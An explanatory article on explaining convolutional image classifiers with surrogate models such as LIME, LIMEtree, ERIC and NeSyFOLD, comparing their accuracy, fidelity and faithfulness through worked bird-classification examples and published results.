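# Explaining convolutional image classifiers with interpretable surrogate models: faithfulness and accuracy

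## What does it mean to explain an image classifier with a simpler model?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as the name of a bird species. Convolutional neural networks are among the most widely used kinds. They contain millions of numerical weights, which training adjusts until the network labels most of its example images correctly. Almost none of these weights has a meaning that a person could state, so the network can name a species correctly without giving a readable reason.

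One way to explain an image classifier is to build a simpler model from units that a person can recognise: segments of the image, recurring visual patterns, parts of an object, or named properties such as "curved beak". The simpler model may imitate the trained network, restate part of it, or replace it. In each case, it matters whether the model's labels are right, whether they match the network's labels, and whether the reasons shown are the ones that produced the output. A good result on one of these is only weak evidence of a good result on the others.

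### From a photograph to a label

ResNet-50 is a common convolutional network with 50 layers of weights. It receives a photograph, such as one of a Scott's oriole (a North American songbird with a black head and a yellow belly), as a grid of numbers, usually 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each. The first layer slides small filters over this grid. Each filter is an array of weights covering 7 by 7 pixels. At each position, the network multiplies the filter's weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. The sum is large where the image resembles the filter's pattern. Because the same filter passes over the whole image, it can detect its pattern anywhere. *Exposing Computer Generated Images by Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) gives the example of a filter that specialises in circles and picks them out wherever they occur.

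The sums form a feature map, a grid that holds one vector for each image location, with one entry (a channel) for each filter. Each later layer applies its own filters to the previous feature map, and the patterns they detect grow more complex with depth. *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (2017) found simple filters such as edge detectors in a network's first layer, and units halfway through the network that responded to the facial features of a cat. The grid also shrinks, because some filters move in steps of two pixels and some layers keep only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. ResNet-50 shrinks it 32-fold in each direction, so the oriole photograph becomes a 7 by 7 grid of vectors with 2,048 channels each.

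The receptive field of such a vector is the region of the input image that can influence it. For a simple chain of layers, Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive its width as

r = 1 + (k₁ − 1) + (k₂ − 1)·s₁ + (k₃ − 1)·s₁·s₂ + …

where k is the width of a layer's filter and s is its stride, the step between positions. ResNet-50 starts with a filter of width 7 and stride 2, followed by a pooling window of width 3. That gives 1 + 6 + 2·2 = 11, so each vector at this depth depends on a patch of 11 by 11 pixels. By the last convolutional layer the width is 483 pixels, more than twice that of the photograph. A vector that sits over the oriole's head can therefore depend on the belly, the branch and the sky as well. The influence is uneven, however. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep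 Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that it follows a bell-shaped curve and occupies only a fraction of the theoretical field. Any method that cuts out a patch and presents it as the source of a vector relies on that concentration, and the patch has no hard edge.

Global average pooling, proposed in *Network In Network* (2013), then replaces each channel with its average over the 49 locations, leaving 2,048 numbers. The last layer, the classification head, has one set of weights per class. For each class, it multiplies the 2,048 averages by the class's weights and adds up the products to get a score, or logit. The standard ResNet-50 produces 1,000 logits, as described in *Identification of Star Clusters in M31 from PAndAS Images* (2025), while a network for 200 bird species needs 200. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities, and the class with the highest logit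 becomes the label.

Suppose a classifier head has only three channels, with averages of 0.6 for one that responds to black heads, 0.5 for yellow bellies and 0.2 for foliage. If the weights for "Scott's oriole" are 4, 3 and −1, the logit is 2.4 + 1.5 − 0.2 = 3.7. Real channels seldom respond to a single recognizable feature.

Averaging and weighting can also be done in either order with the same result. *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (Tan, Zhou and Chen, 2024) uses x for the feature map, with one row per location, and v for the weight vector of one class. The product xvᵀ contains one number per location, and the logit is the average of those numbers, plus a constant in some heads.

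### What a heatmap leaves out

The numbers in xvᵀ can be drawn over the photograph in colour as a heatmap of the evidence for a class. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced the best-known method of this type. The method computes how strongly a class's logit responds to small changes in each channel of the last convolutional feature map, and averages this gradient over all locations to get one weight per channel. It then takes the weighted sum of the channels, sets negative values to zero and displays the result as a coarse heatmap over the image. For a network that ends like ResNet-50, the result is xvᵀ with its negative values set to zero, up to a constant factor.

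Such a map reduces the 2,048 channels at each location to a single number, so it doesn't show what kind of evidence the network found there. In the toy head, a black-head response of 0.75 contributes 0.75 × 4 = 3, and a yellow-belly response of 1 contributes 1 × 3 = 3, so both locations get the same colour. Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge this problem, using a photograph of a cat as an example. Their map easily locates the cat but doesn't make clear why the network classified it as a "tiger cat". They add a finer pixel-level map, which highlights stripes and pointed ears.

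Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, shows nearly identical heatmaps for the classes "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" in one picture of a dog. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, describe a ResNet-50 that labelled an astronaut on the moon as a shovel. A heatmap marked the important region but did not help explain the mistake. Their method, which breaks the network's features into recurring components, found components that people looking at image crops named "dirt" and "ski pants", of the sort worn to shovel snow. This explanation is far more useful, although the names could be wrong. Some heatmap methods have a more basic defect. *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) cites an earlier check in which they produced similar maps for a trained network and for one with random weights.

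### Imitating, rewriting or replacing the network

A simpler model can help explain an image classifier's decision by identifying the units behind it. The value of that explanation depends on how the simpler model relates to the base network, which is the trained classifier being explained.

A surrogate is a separate model, built from readable units, that approximates the base network's outputs. For example, *ERIC* (Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi, 2020) reduces each filter's response to "active" or "inactive" and extracts logical rules that approximate the rest of the network. A surrogate may also cover only the neighbourhood of a single image, as in the LIME method from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016). In both cases the base network stays in use, and the surrogate will usually disagree with it on some images.

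An exact rewriting avoids that disagreement. Tan and colleagues split the weight vector of each class into a small number of parts,

v = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ,

so that the logit for "Scott's oriole" becomes a sum of contributions that they read as, say, head, wing and belly. The logits stay the same, and so does every label. But exactness by itself is easy to get. Anyone can pick k − 1 arbitrary vectors and let the last one make up the difference, and the sum will still equal v. The value of a rewriting therefore rests on separate evidence that its parts correspond to something in the image. It also covers only the head, while the convolutional layers that produce x remain as opaque as before.

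Surrogates and rewritings are both post-hoc, meaning they are made after training and leave the base network unchanged. A model that is interpretable by design replaces the network and makes its own predictions through readable units. One family, which includes ProtoPNet, compares image patches with learned examples of object parts; *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025) surveys 53 papers on it. Concept bottleneck models first predict named properties and then use them to predict the species. Models interpretable by design have no separate network whose predictions they could fail to match, but they may require retraining and may lose some accuracy.

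Rudin recommends this arrangement in high-stakes settings, arguing that interpretable models provide explanations that are faithful to what they compute. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, reply that a claim of inherent interpretability needs checking like any other. They give the example of attention mechanisms in language models, which researchers considered interpretable until later experiments cast doubt on this. Their caution seems right for image models too. The final weighted sum can be inspected, but its inputs usually come from convolutional layers with very wide receptive fields, so a score labeled "curved beak" may depend on much of the image besides the beak.

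### Accuracy, fidelity and faithfulness

Accuracy is the share of images that a model labels correctly. Fidelity is how closely a surrogate's outputs match those of the base network. The simplest measure of fidelity is the share of images on which both give the same label, whether or not that label is correct. Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the model's output depends on.

Equal accuracy does not imply high fidelity. Consider a network and a surrogate that each label 80 of 100 images correctly. Their agreement depends on where the errors fall:

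| | Same errors, same wrong labels | Errors on different images |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 80 | 60 |
| Only the network right | 0 | 20 |
| Only the surrogate right | 0 | 20 |
| Both wrong, same label | 20 | 0 |
| Accuracy of each model | 80% | 80% |
| Fidelity | 100% | 60% |

Two models with accuracies a and b agree on at least a + b − 1 of the images and at most 1 − |a − b|. On one test with three kinds of road scene, Townsend and colleagues report 90.2% accuracy for the network and 81.6% for the extracted rules. Fidelity, the share of images on which the two agree, could therefore be anywhere from 71.8% to 91.4%, so it has to be measured separately.

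A surrogate and a network can also agree on the label but give the classes different scores. For example, the network might score "Scott's oriole" barely above the next species, while the surrogate scores it far above. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, therefore compare the outputs for all classes. They call the result "faithfulness", but they measure a demanding form of fidelity, which is how well a simple combination of the explanation's own components reproduces the network's outputs.

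A surrogate with perfect fidelity can still give unfaithful explanations. Suppose 100 photographs show two species, one with a black head and a yellow belly, the other with a brown head and a white belly. The network's output depends only on the head, and the surrogate's depends only on the belly. The two models agree on all 100 images, but the surrogate's explanation is wrong for every one. Detecting the difference would take an image that combines the features differently, such as an edited photograph with a black head and a white belly, rather than more photographs of the same two species.

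Rudin gives a higher-stakes example involving COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores and concluded from it that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race in such data, so a model that uses race can mimic one that does not. Rudin does not establish that COMPAS ignores race, only that ProPublica's simple model could not show whether COMPAS uses it.

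Jacovi and Goldberg trace the underlying error to the common assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Experiments on text classifiers had already produced counterexamples, in which a model mimicked another model's predictions but had different explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg also distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. Human judges can rate only plausibility, since anyone who knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. A more direct check of faithfulness is to erase the evidence cited in an explanation and see whether the model's output changes. However, Kumar and Ahuja point out that an image with a blank patch may be unlike anything in the training data, so the network's response to it may mean little. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that faithfulness should be treated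 as a matter of degree, for particular models and inputs.

### The CUB dataset

Checks of this kind require a record of what each image contains, such as where the head is and whether the belly is yellow. Few datasets have one, and Elhadri and colleagues list the shortage of part annotations among the obstacles to evaluating part-based models. Much of the evidence therefore comes from CUB-200-2011, or CUB, which contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, most with 60 images each. Wah, Branson and colleagues collected the photographs from Flickr and described them in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* (2011). The standard split, which *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) follows, assigns 5,994 images to training and 5,794 to testing.

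Paid online workers marked the pixel positions of 15 body parts in every photograph, and each final position (a keypoint) is the median over five workers. They also answered questions about 312 yes-or-no attributes in 28 groups. The belly colour group, for example, has 15 options. Researchers can use the keypoints to test whether a patch that supposedly shows a head lies on the head. *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (2022) built its benchmark mainly on CUB for this reason. The attributes supply the named properties that concept bottleneck models need. The task also suits research on explanations because all 200 species share the same basic parts and differ in details that a person can point to, although even expert bird watchers find some sparrows hard to tell apart.

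The attribute labels are much noisier than the species labels. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, note that a single worker labelled the attributes of each image. Most concept bottleneck research uses a processed version with 112 attributes, in which a majority vote gives every image of a species the same labels, so a bird whose tail is out of view is still labelled with its species' tail pattern. The processed labels agree with the per-image ones on only about 82% of image–attribute pairs. The researchers also trained classifiers on the per-image attribute labels alone. The best reached 37.5% species accuracy, compared with the more than 70% reported for widely used concept models. They treat the lower figure as a reference point, not a ceiling, because a photograph can contain finer evidence than a yes-or-no label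 records.

Caltech, which distributes the dataset, warns that some CUB photographs also appear in ImageNet, a large collection that researchers commonly use to pretrain networks. A pretrained network may therefore have already been trained on some of its test images.

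## How can a simple model explain one prediction?

A surrogate that imitates a network on every possible photograph is usually either complicated or inaccurate. LIME, from Ribeiro and colleagues, makes the task easier by imitating the network only around one photograph. It records the network's output for many altered copies of that photograph and fits a simple model to the results. Because it needs only inputs and outputs, it works with any image classifier.

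### How LIME works

A segmentation algorithm first cuts the photograph into segments of similar colour, called superpixels. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, counted about 60 per photograph on average. LIME then hides random subsets of these segments. A list of ones and zeros, called a mask, marks each segment as visible (1) or hidden (0). The standard software hides each segment with probability one half, replacing it with a flat patch of its average colour. The network classifies 1,000 such copies by default, and LIME records the probability of one chosen class for each. Finally, LIME fits a linear model with one coefficient per segment, giving more weight to copies with fewer hidden segments. The segments with the largest positive coefficients, usually five, form the explanation.

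Formally, the explanation of an image x is the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))².

Here f is the network's probability for the chosen class, z is an altered copy and z′ is its mask. The local loss L adds up the squared differences between network and surrogate over all copies. The closeness weight πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D between copy and original grows, and the width σ sets how quickly. The penalty Ω(g) measures complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues set it to zero for models with at most K non-zero coefficients and to infinity for all others, so an explanation includes at most K segments. Finding the best K segments exactly would take too long, so they select segments with the lasso, a regression method that pushes most coefficients to zero, and then refit the remaining coefficients.

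Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on text classifiers that used at most ten known words per review, and it recovered more than 90% of those words. For images, they deliberately trained a bad classifier that labelled an animal a wolf whenever the picture had snow or a light background at the bottom. Of 27 graduate students who saw its predictions, 12 mentioned snow as a possible cause. After the students saw LIME's explanations, 25 mentioned it. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3.

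### An example with three segments

Suppose the photograph of the Scott's oriole has only three segments: head, belly and branch. The (invented) network output for "Scott's oriole" depends on the head and belly, as shown below, and the branch makes no difference. Let the closeness weight halve with each hidden segment, and let LIME query all eight masks once. The best linear model is then

g = −0.15 + 0.55·head + 0.45·belly + 0·branch.

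| Visible, with or without the branch | Total weight of the two masks | Network | Linear surrogate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head and belly | 1.5 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Head only | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.40 | −0.10 |
| Belly only | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| Neither | 0.375 | 0.05 | −0.15 | 0.20 |

The weighted squared errors add up to 0.03375. Dividing by the total weight of 3.375 gives a mean squared error of 0.01, the lowest any linear model can achieve. The head adds 0.70 to the network's output when the belly is visible and 0.25 when it is not, but a linear model gives the head the same weight in both cases. An exact formula would need an extra term, 0.45·head·belly. The surrogate still accounts for 92% of the weighted variance in the network's outputs (R² = 0.92), so a linear model can fit well overall while missing a large interaction.

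Real networks show such interactions too. In *LIMEtree*, Sokol and Flach (2020) examined a photograph that a network labelled "Eskimo dog" with 83% probability. LIME gave the photograph's two most important segments coefficients of about 0.4 and 0.3. But the probability was 77% with only the first segment visible, and revealing the second raised it by only 4 percentage points.

### Replacing the linear model with a tree

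Sokol and Flach's own method, LIMEtree, uses a multi-output regression tree as the surrogate. Each branching point tests whether one segment is visible, and each leaf stores predicted probabilities for several classes. In the oriole example, a tree that splits on the head and then the belly needs four leaves to reproduce all eight outputs exactly. One tree can show that hiding the head makes "Scott's oriole" less likely and another species more likely, whereas LIME fits a separate model for each class.

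LIMEtree guarantees perfect local fidelity, but the scope of this guarantee depends on the size of the tree. Suppose a smaller tree splits on the belly only if the head is visible. Its "head hidden" leaf covers four masks, for which the network's output is 0.20 or 0.05. An ordinary regression tree would store the weighted average of these outputs, 0.15. LIMEtree instead stores 0.20, the network's output for the mask in that leaf with the fewest hidden segments. A statement read from the tree, such as "hiding the head lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.20", is then exactly right. But if the belly is hidden as well, the tree still predicts 0.20 while the network's output is 0.05.

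A tree that matches the network on every mask must be complete, with one leaf per mask. It needs 8 leaves for three segments, 1,024 for ten and over a quadrillion for fifty. Such a tree is a lookup table of the network's outputs and doesn't simplify them. Sokol and Flach reply that users don't need to read the whole tree, because answers to "what if?" questions stay short however large the tree grows. They also suggest merging segments by hand into a few meaningful ones.

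Both forms of the guarantee require a bijection between masks and images, meaning that each mask produces exactly one image and each image comes from exactly one mask. A fixed fill colour normally achieves this. A random fill does not, because the same mask could produce different images and different outputs. A fixed fill can still fail. If black paint covers a segment that was already black, two masks give the same image. The tree still matches the network on both masks, but the distinction between hidden and visible is meaningless for that segment.

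Even a complete tree matches the network only on altered copies of one photograph, made with one segmentation and one way of filling hidden segments. Some behaviour also can't be explained by which segments are visible or hidden. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned images "retro".

*LIMETREE* (Sokol and Flach, 2025) compared the two methods on three image datasets. The table gives the mean loss for the network's top three classes together. "Relabelled" trees store the network's outputs in their leaves. Depth is relative to a complete tree.

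| Dataset and network | LIME | Tree, 66% depth | Relabelled tree, 75% depth | Complete tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, Inception v3 | 0.0272 | 0.0048 | 0.0053 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-56 | 0.0691 | 0.0217 | 0.0278 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100, RepVGG | 0.0242 | 0.0048 | 0.0054 | 0 |

The losses of zero follow from the design, because the researchers fitted the trees to every possible mask and measured the loss on the same masks. The other gains are real but come from much larger models. With nine segments, a tree at 66% depth can have up to 64 leaves, while LIME's model has nine coefficients and a constant. On tabular data, where the bijection fails, relabelling made the results worse. On a wine dataset, the loss for the top class was 0.554, compared with 0.029 for LIME.

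Sokol and Flach also ran a pilot study with eight people, which is too few for conclusive results. Six of them had a background in machine learning. The participants saw images containing three objects and judged how the presence of one object affected the network's confidence in another. They answered 25% more questions correctly with LIMEtree than with LIME. However, they all found LIME easy to use and LIMEtree difficult, which the researchers take as a sign that participants were overconfident when using LIME.

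### Complexity, fidelity and coverage

A larger tree increases fidelity but is more complex. Reducing coverage, the size of the region in which the surrogate has to match the network, can also increase fidelity. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Understanding surrogate explanations* with a small neural network that separates two crescent-shaped groups of points. They drew circles of different sizes around one point, sampled 2,000 points inside each circle and fitted a linear classifier to the network's labels. The linear classifiers generally agreed with the network better in smaller circles. But the coefficient of one feature was positive in the largest circle and negative in the smaller ones, so whether that feature counted for or against the prediction depended on the radius.

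The oriole example behaves similarly, without the change of sign. If all eight masks count equally, the head's coefficient is 0.475. It approaches 0.70 as the weight shifts to the copies closest to the original. Both numbers correctly describe the network, over different ranges of images. A very small region is easy to fit but of little use, because the explanation holds for almost nothing except the original image. Poyiadzi and colleagues therefore recommend fitting surrogates over a range of sizes and checking how the coefficients change. For LIME, that would mean varying the width σ, which users tend to leave at its default.

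### Sensitivity to segments and samples

The segmentation determines which image regions an explanation can include. Garreau and Mardaoui calculated LIME's coefficients for a simple detector that fires only if every part of a shape is visible. If the shape lies within one segment, that segment gets a coefficient of 1. If it spans p segments, each gets about 1/2^(p−1) when the closeness weights are nearly equal, so a shape split across five segments gives each a coefficient of about 0.06. Even a small part of the shape in a second segment halves the first segment's coefficient.

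Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, found that the segmentation method strongly affected how consistently LIME ranked segments for a ResNet-50 that classifies scanned documents. They ran LIME repeatedly on the same pages with different random masks and compared the rankings. The average rank correlation between runs was only 0.43 with Quickshift, LIME's default segmentation algorithm. It was 0.79 with SLIC, another common algorithm, and 0.93 when the segments were boxes around blocks of text. More stable rankings did not guarantee that the surrogate fit the network better, since SLIC had a lower R² than Quickshift (0.22 against 0.39), and even the text boxes reached only 0.56. R² values this low are a serious problem because, as *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) points out, LIME's coefficients are meaningful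 only if the surrogate approximates the network.

The choice of segments also affected whether LIME exposed a known flaw in this dataset, which is that many pages carry identification codes that reveal their class. In a sample of 60 pages, LIME with text boxes ranked the code as the most important segment on 15. With SLIC, the code ranked in the top five on only 5 of those 15 pages and averaged about 39th on the other 10.

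More samples make the rankings more stable, but the number needed can be large. Garreau and Mardaoui proved that LIME's coefficients converge as samples accumulate, though their proof requires a sample size that grows with the seventh power of the number of segments. The default sampling also produces few copies close to the original. With 60 segments, fewer than one copy in 10,000 hides a quarter of them or less. *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (2024) links poor explanations to samples that cover the range of the network's outputs unevenly, and proposes stratified sampling as a remedy.

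### Unrealistic images

Hiding segments creates images unlike any photograph. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out small squares of ImageNet photographs and gave the results to a ResNet-50. Once a quarter of a picture was black, the network's labels had little to do with the original content. It increasingly predicted classes such as "maze" and "crossword puzzle", which resemble the pattern of squares. LIME usually hides about half of the segments, so it may largely be measuring the network's response to the mask. Consistent with this, when the researchers repeated LIME with eight fill colours, the top-ranked regions agreed across colours hardly more than randomly chosen regions would. Deletion tests for discovered concepts have the same problem.

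Sokol and Flach saw the effect in their dog photograph. With all but the most important segment hidden, the probability of "Eskimo dog" was 77% when each hidden segment was filled with its own average colour and 9% when the fill was black. They also noted that snow filled with its average colour still looks like snow, and questioned the importance Ribeiro and colleagues had given to snow. However, Sokol and Flach used a different network, and Ribeiro and colleagues had checked their own classifier's dependence on snow separately, on 60 further images.

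A model's owner could also exploit the difference between real and altered images. Slack and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), cited by Garreau and Mardaoui, that a model can behave one way on ordinary inputs and another on the altered inputs that such methods create. The surrogate then faithfully describes behaviour that never occurs in normal use.

One response is to train the network on partly hidden images, which Jain and colleagues found made a ResNet's labels much more stable. But the explanation then describes the retrained network, not the original. Jain and colleagues prefer vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches and can leave some out. Convolutional networks cannot leave patches out, but *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian, 2022) comes close by applying the mask to the feature maps inside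 the network. This worked much better with LIME than filling the hidden regions with black or grey, although the outline of a hidden region can still reveal the class. It also requires access to the network's layers, which LIME does not normally need.

Another reply is to fill the gaps with plausible content from a generative model, as *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) proposed. In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) used a newer model and produced far more realistic images. In one photograph of a sticking plaster, LIME failed to rank the plaster first with any of eight fill-colour rules, but succeeded with the generated fill. Over 100 images, a score based on how well the network classifies a crop around the highlighted region improved modestly, from −1.63 to −1.82 (lower is better). Explanations took about 12 seconds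 instead of 4 and were slightly less stable. The generative model sometimes redrew the object it was supposed to remove, using traces left at the edge of the gap. Widening the gap by a few pixels helped, but it also hid parts of neighbouring segments, making it less clear which segment caused a change in the output.

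## Can a network's filters be turned into a decision tree or a set of rules?

A LIME explanation holds only for one photograph and close variations of it, and it uses only the network's inputs and outputs. Another kind of surrogate covers all photographs and is built from filters inside the network, in a late convolutional layer, which often respond to objects or their parts. If one filter responds to beds and another to sinks, a list of rules about which filters are active might reproduce what the remaining layers do.

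Most of these methods follow the same steps. They pass the training images through the network, measure how strongly each filter in the late layers responds to each image, and use a threshold to mark the filter as active or inactive for that image. A learning algorithm then looks for a decision tree or a set of rules that reproduces the network's labels from the filters' active or inactive states. Finally, a person or a program names each filter after what appears in the image regions that activate it most strongly.

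### From activations to a rule

A filter produces one number per location, so the first step is to combine these numbers into a single measure of how strongly it responded. ERIC adds up their absolute values. NeSyFOLD, a later method (Padalkar, Wang and Gupta, 2024), takes the square root of the sum of their squares. Both discard where the filter responded.

Suppose a network has three filters, which respond to black heads, yellow bellies and foliage. The network outputs "Scott's oriole" whenever 4·head + 3·belly − foliage exceeds 3. ERIC sets each filter's threshold to that filter's mean strength over the training images. For the six invented images below, the thresholds are 0.55 for the head and 0.40 for both the belly and foliage.

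| Image | Head | Belly | Foliage | Network's score | Network's label | Active filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 5.8 | oriole | head, belly |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 4.0 | oriole | head, belly, foliage |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 3.8 | oriole | head |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.5 | other | head |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 2.2 | other | belly |
| 6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | −0.3 | other | foliage |

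The rule "Scott's oriole if head" agrees with the network on five of the six images, a fidelity of 83%. A longer rule can't do better, because images 3 and 4 have the same active filters but different labels. The network's score depends on the difference between 0.9 and 0.6, and the threshold removes that difference.

A head threshold of 0.65 would separate the two images and raise fidelity to 100%. But ERIC computes the threshold from the filter's average alone, and the same threshold applies to every class. NeSyFOLD sets the threshold to 0.6 times the mean plus 0.7 times the standard deviation, which gives about 0.56 here and leaves fidelity unchanged.

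Other designs keep more information. In *Learning local discrete features in explainable-by-design convolutional neural networks*, Kaplanoglou and Diamantaras (2024) record, in order, which filters respond most strongly at each location. In *Neurosymbolic models based on hybrids of convolutional neural networks and decision trees*, Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán (2025) use trees that test a weighted sum of a few features at each branch point. Such a test could separate images 3 and 4, but it is harder to read than "head active".

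### Logical relations and default rules

ERIC grows an ordinary decision tree from the filters' on/off values. Each branch point tests one filter, and each path from the root to a leaf becomes a rule. The tree stops growing at a set depth, or when a branch would hold less than 1% of its parent's images. ERIC then merges rules where it can. For example, if "A and B" and "A and not B" lead to the same class, it replaces them with "A".

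Townsend and colleagues tested ERIC on VGG16, an older convolutional network with 512 filters in its last convolutional layer. They trained the network on photographs of five kinds of road scene, three kinds at a time, which gives ten combinations. Each extracted program had 25 to 36 rules, with 127 to 197 conditions in total, and the smallest program used 33 filters. On test images, the programs were 0.1 to 21.3 percentage points less accurate than the network. The smallest gap was for desert roads, forest roads and highways, where the network scored 81.5% and the rules 81.4%, though such close accuracies do not guarantee high fidelity.

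One extracted rule is "street if crowd and not grass", where "crowd" and "grass" are names the researchers gave to filters. Townsend and colleagues point out that nobody would reason this way about streets in general, but the rule works when the only alternatives are deserts and forests. They also tried to extract rules for several layers at once, linking each layer's filters to those in the layer before. Accuracy fell with each added layer, and the set of rules grew exponentially. The rules are therefore practical mainly for replacing the end of the network, and the layers that compute the filters' responses stay opaque.

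NeSyFOLD produces shorter lists by learning default rules with exceptions. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, give the example "bedroom if bed and pillow and not sink". The learning algorithm, FOLD-SE-M, adds conditions until a rule covers many images of a class and few others. If the rule still covers some images of other classes, the algorithm swaps the roles of the two groups and learns a rule for the exceptions. One setting limits how many images of other classes the default part may cover for each image of the right class, and another sets the minimum number of images per rule. The first rule in the list whose conditions hold determines an image's class.

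Padalkar and colleagues also combined NeSyFOLD with Elite BackProp, a training method that strengthens a few filters for each class and suppresses the rest. The table compares both versions with published results for ERIC, whose code is proprietary. Each cell gives fidelity, accuracy and size (the total number of conditions).

| Images | Network's accuracy | ERIC | NeSyFOLD | NeSyFOLD with sparse training |
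|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 kinds of room | 97% | 89%, 89%, 52 | 93%, 92%, 28 | 93%, 92%, 12 |
| 3 kinds of room | 94% | 82%, 81%, 118 | 85%, 84%, 49 | 87%, 86%, 16 |
| 5 kinds of room | 85% | 65%, 63%, 171 | 67%, 64%, 131 | 70%, 67%, 30 |
| 10 kinds of room | 70% | 39%, 36%, 208 | 46%, 42%, 131 | 49%, 44%, 65 |
| 43 traffic signs | 98% | 73%, 73%, 626 | 75%, 75%, 418 | 85%, 85%, 99 |

With two classes, 12 conditions give a useful summary of the network, reproducing 93% of its labels. With ten classes, even the best rules disagree with the network on about half of the images. Padalkar and colleagues attribute the decline to the thresholds, because more filters have to carry information about more classes and each filter loses some of it when its output is thresholded. A weak network is not the only cause, because the network trained on traffic signs labels 98% of them correctly, yet NeSyFOLD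 without sparse training matches its labels on only 75%.

Sparse training shortened the rules by 70% on average across the datasets, from 120 conditions to 36, usually without lowering fidelity. However, it requires 50 more rounds of training, so the shorter rules describe the retrained network, not the original. The results on traffic signs varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points.

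Padalkar and colleagues also propose using the rules to make predictions, in place of all the layers after the last convolutional one. Accuracy then matters more than fidelity, and a drop from 98% to 75% would rule out many uses. Two follow-ups change the training to reduce this drop. Padalkar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters*, train filters to respond to particular classes. *Symbolic rule extraction from attention guided sparse representations in vision transformers* reports that rules extracted from a layer trained to produce sparse, nearly on/off concepts were 5.14% more accurate than a standard vision transformer.

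### Grouping images by the reasons for their scores

*Interpreting CNNs via Decision Trees* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2018) builds a decision tree without treating filters as simply on or off. The method first retrains the network with an extra loss that pushes each late filter to respond at a single location in the image, or nowhere. The loss needs no part annotations. It favours filters that respond to one object part, on the assumption that a pattern repeated across the image is more likely to be a texture.

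The layers after these filters consist of weighted sums and steps that set negative values to zero. For any one image, it is fixed which values become zero, so together these layers act as a single weighted sum. Zhang and colleagues compress it to one strength x and one weight g per filter, which gives an approximate score for the class:

y ≈ g₁x₁ + g₂x₂ + … + b

The weights differ between images. An image of a standing bird might get its score mainly from filters for the head, and an image of a flying bird from filters for the wings. Zhang and colleagues call the weights for one image the rationale of the prediction.

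The algorithm builds the tree from the bottom up. Each training image of the class starts as its own leaf, with its own weights. At each step, the algorithm merges the two groups whose merger least weakens the separation between the class and other images, relative to the number of images in the two groups. The merged group gets a shared set of weights, with zero weight for most of the less important filters. Merging stops when it no longer improves the balance between separation and a small number of groups. To explain a new image, the method starts at the root and repeatedly moves down to the group whose weights are closest in direction to the image's own. A person can stop near the top for a general explanation or continue down for a more specific one.

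The branching points therefore don't test anything about the picture, unlike those in ERIC or in ProtoTree, a network that classifies by comparing object parts. The tree is a hierarchy of explanations for the score of one class. On CUB, Zhang and colleagues ignored the species and trained networks to tell birds from random images, so the results don't show which parts separate one species from another. For VGG16, the levels of the tree compare as follows.

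| Level of the tree | Groups | Overlap with the network's filter contributions | Accuracy | Error in the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 5 | 0.21 | 91.5% | 7.5% |
| 10th | 64 | 0.28 | 88.3% | 10.1% |
| 100th | 430 | 0.37 | 88.9% | 8.3% |
| Leaves | one per image | 1.00 | 85.3% | 0% |

The network's own accuracy was 96.5%. The overlap is 1 if the tree gives every filter the same contribution it has in the network's weighted sum. It is always 1 at the leaves because each leaf stores the weights of one image. The five groups that a person would want to read have an overlap of only 0.21, compared with 0.47 for AlexNet, an older and smaller network. Accuracy is lowest at the leaves. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the method's focus on what images of the class have in common, with little regard to other images.

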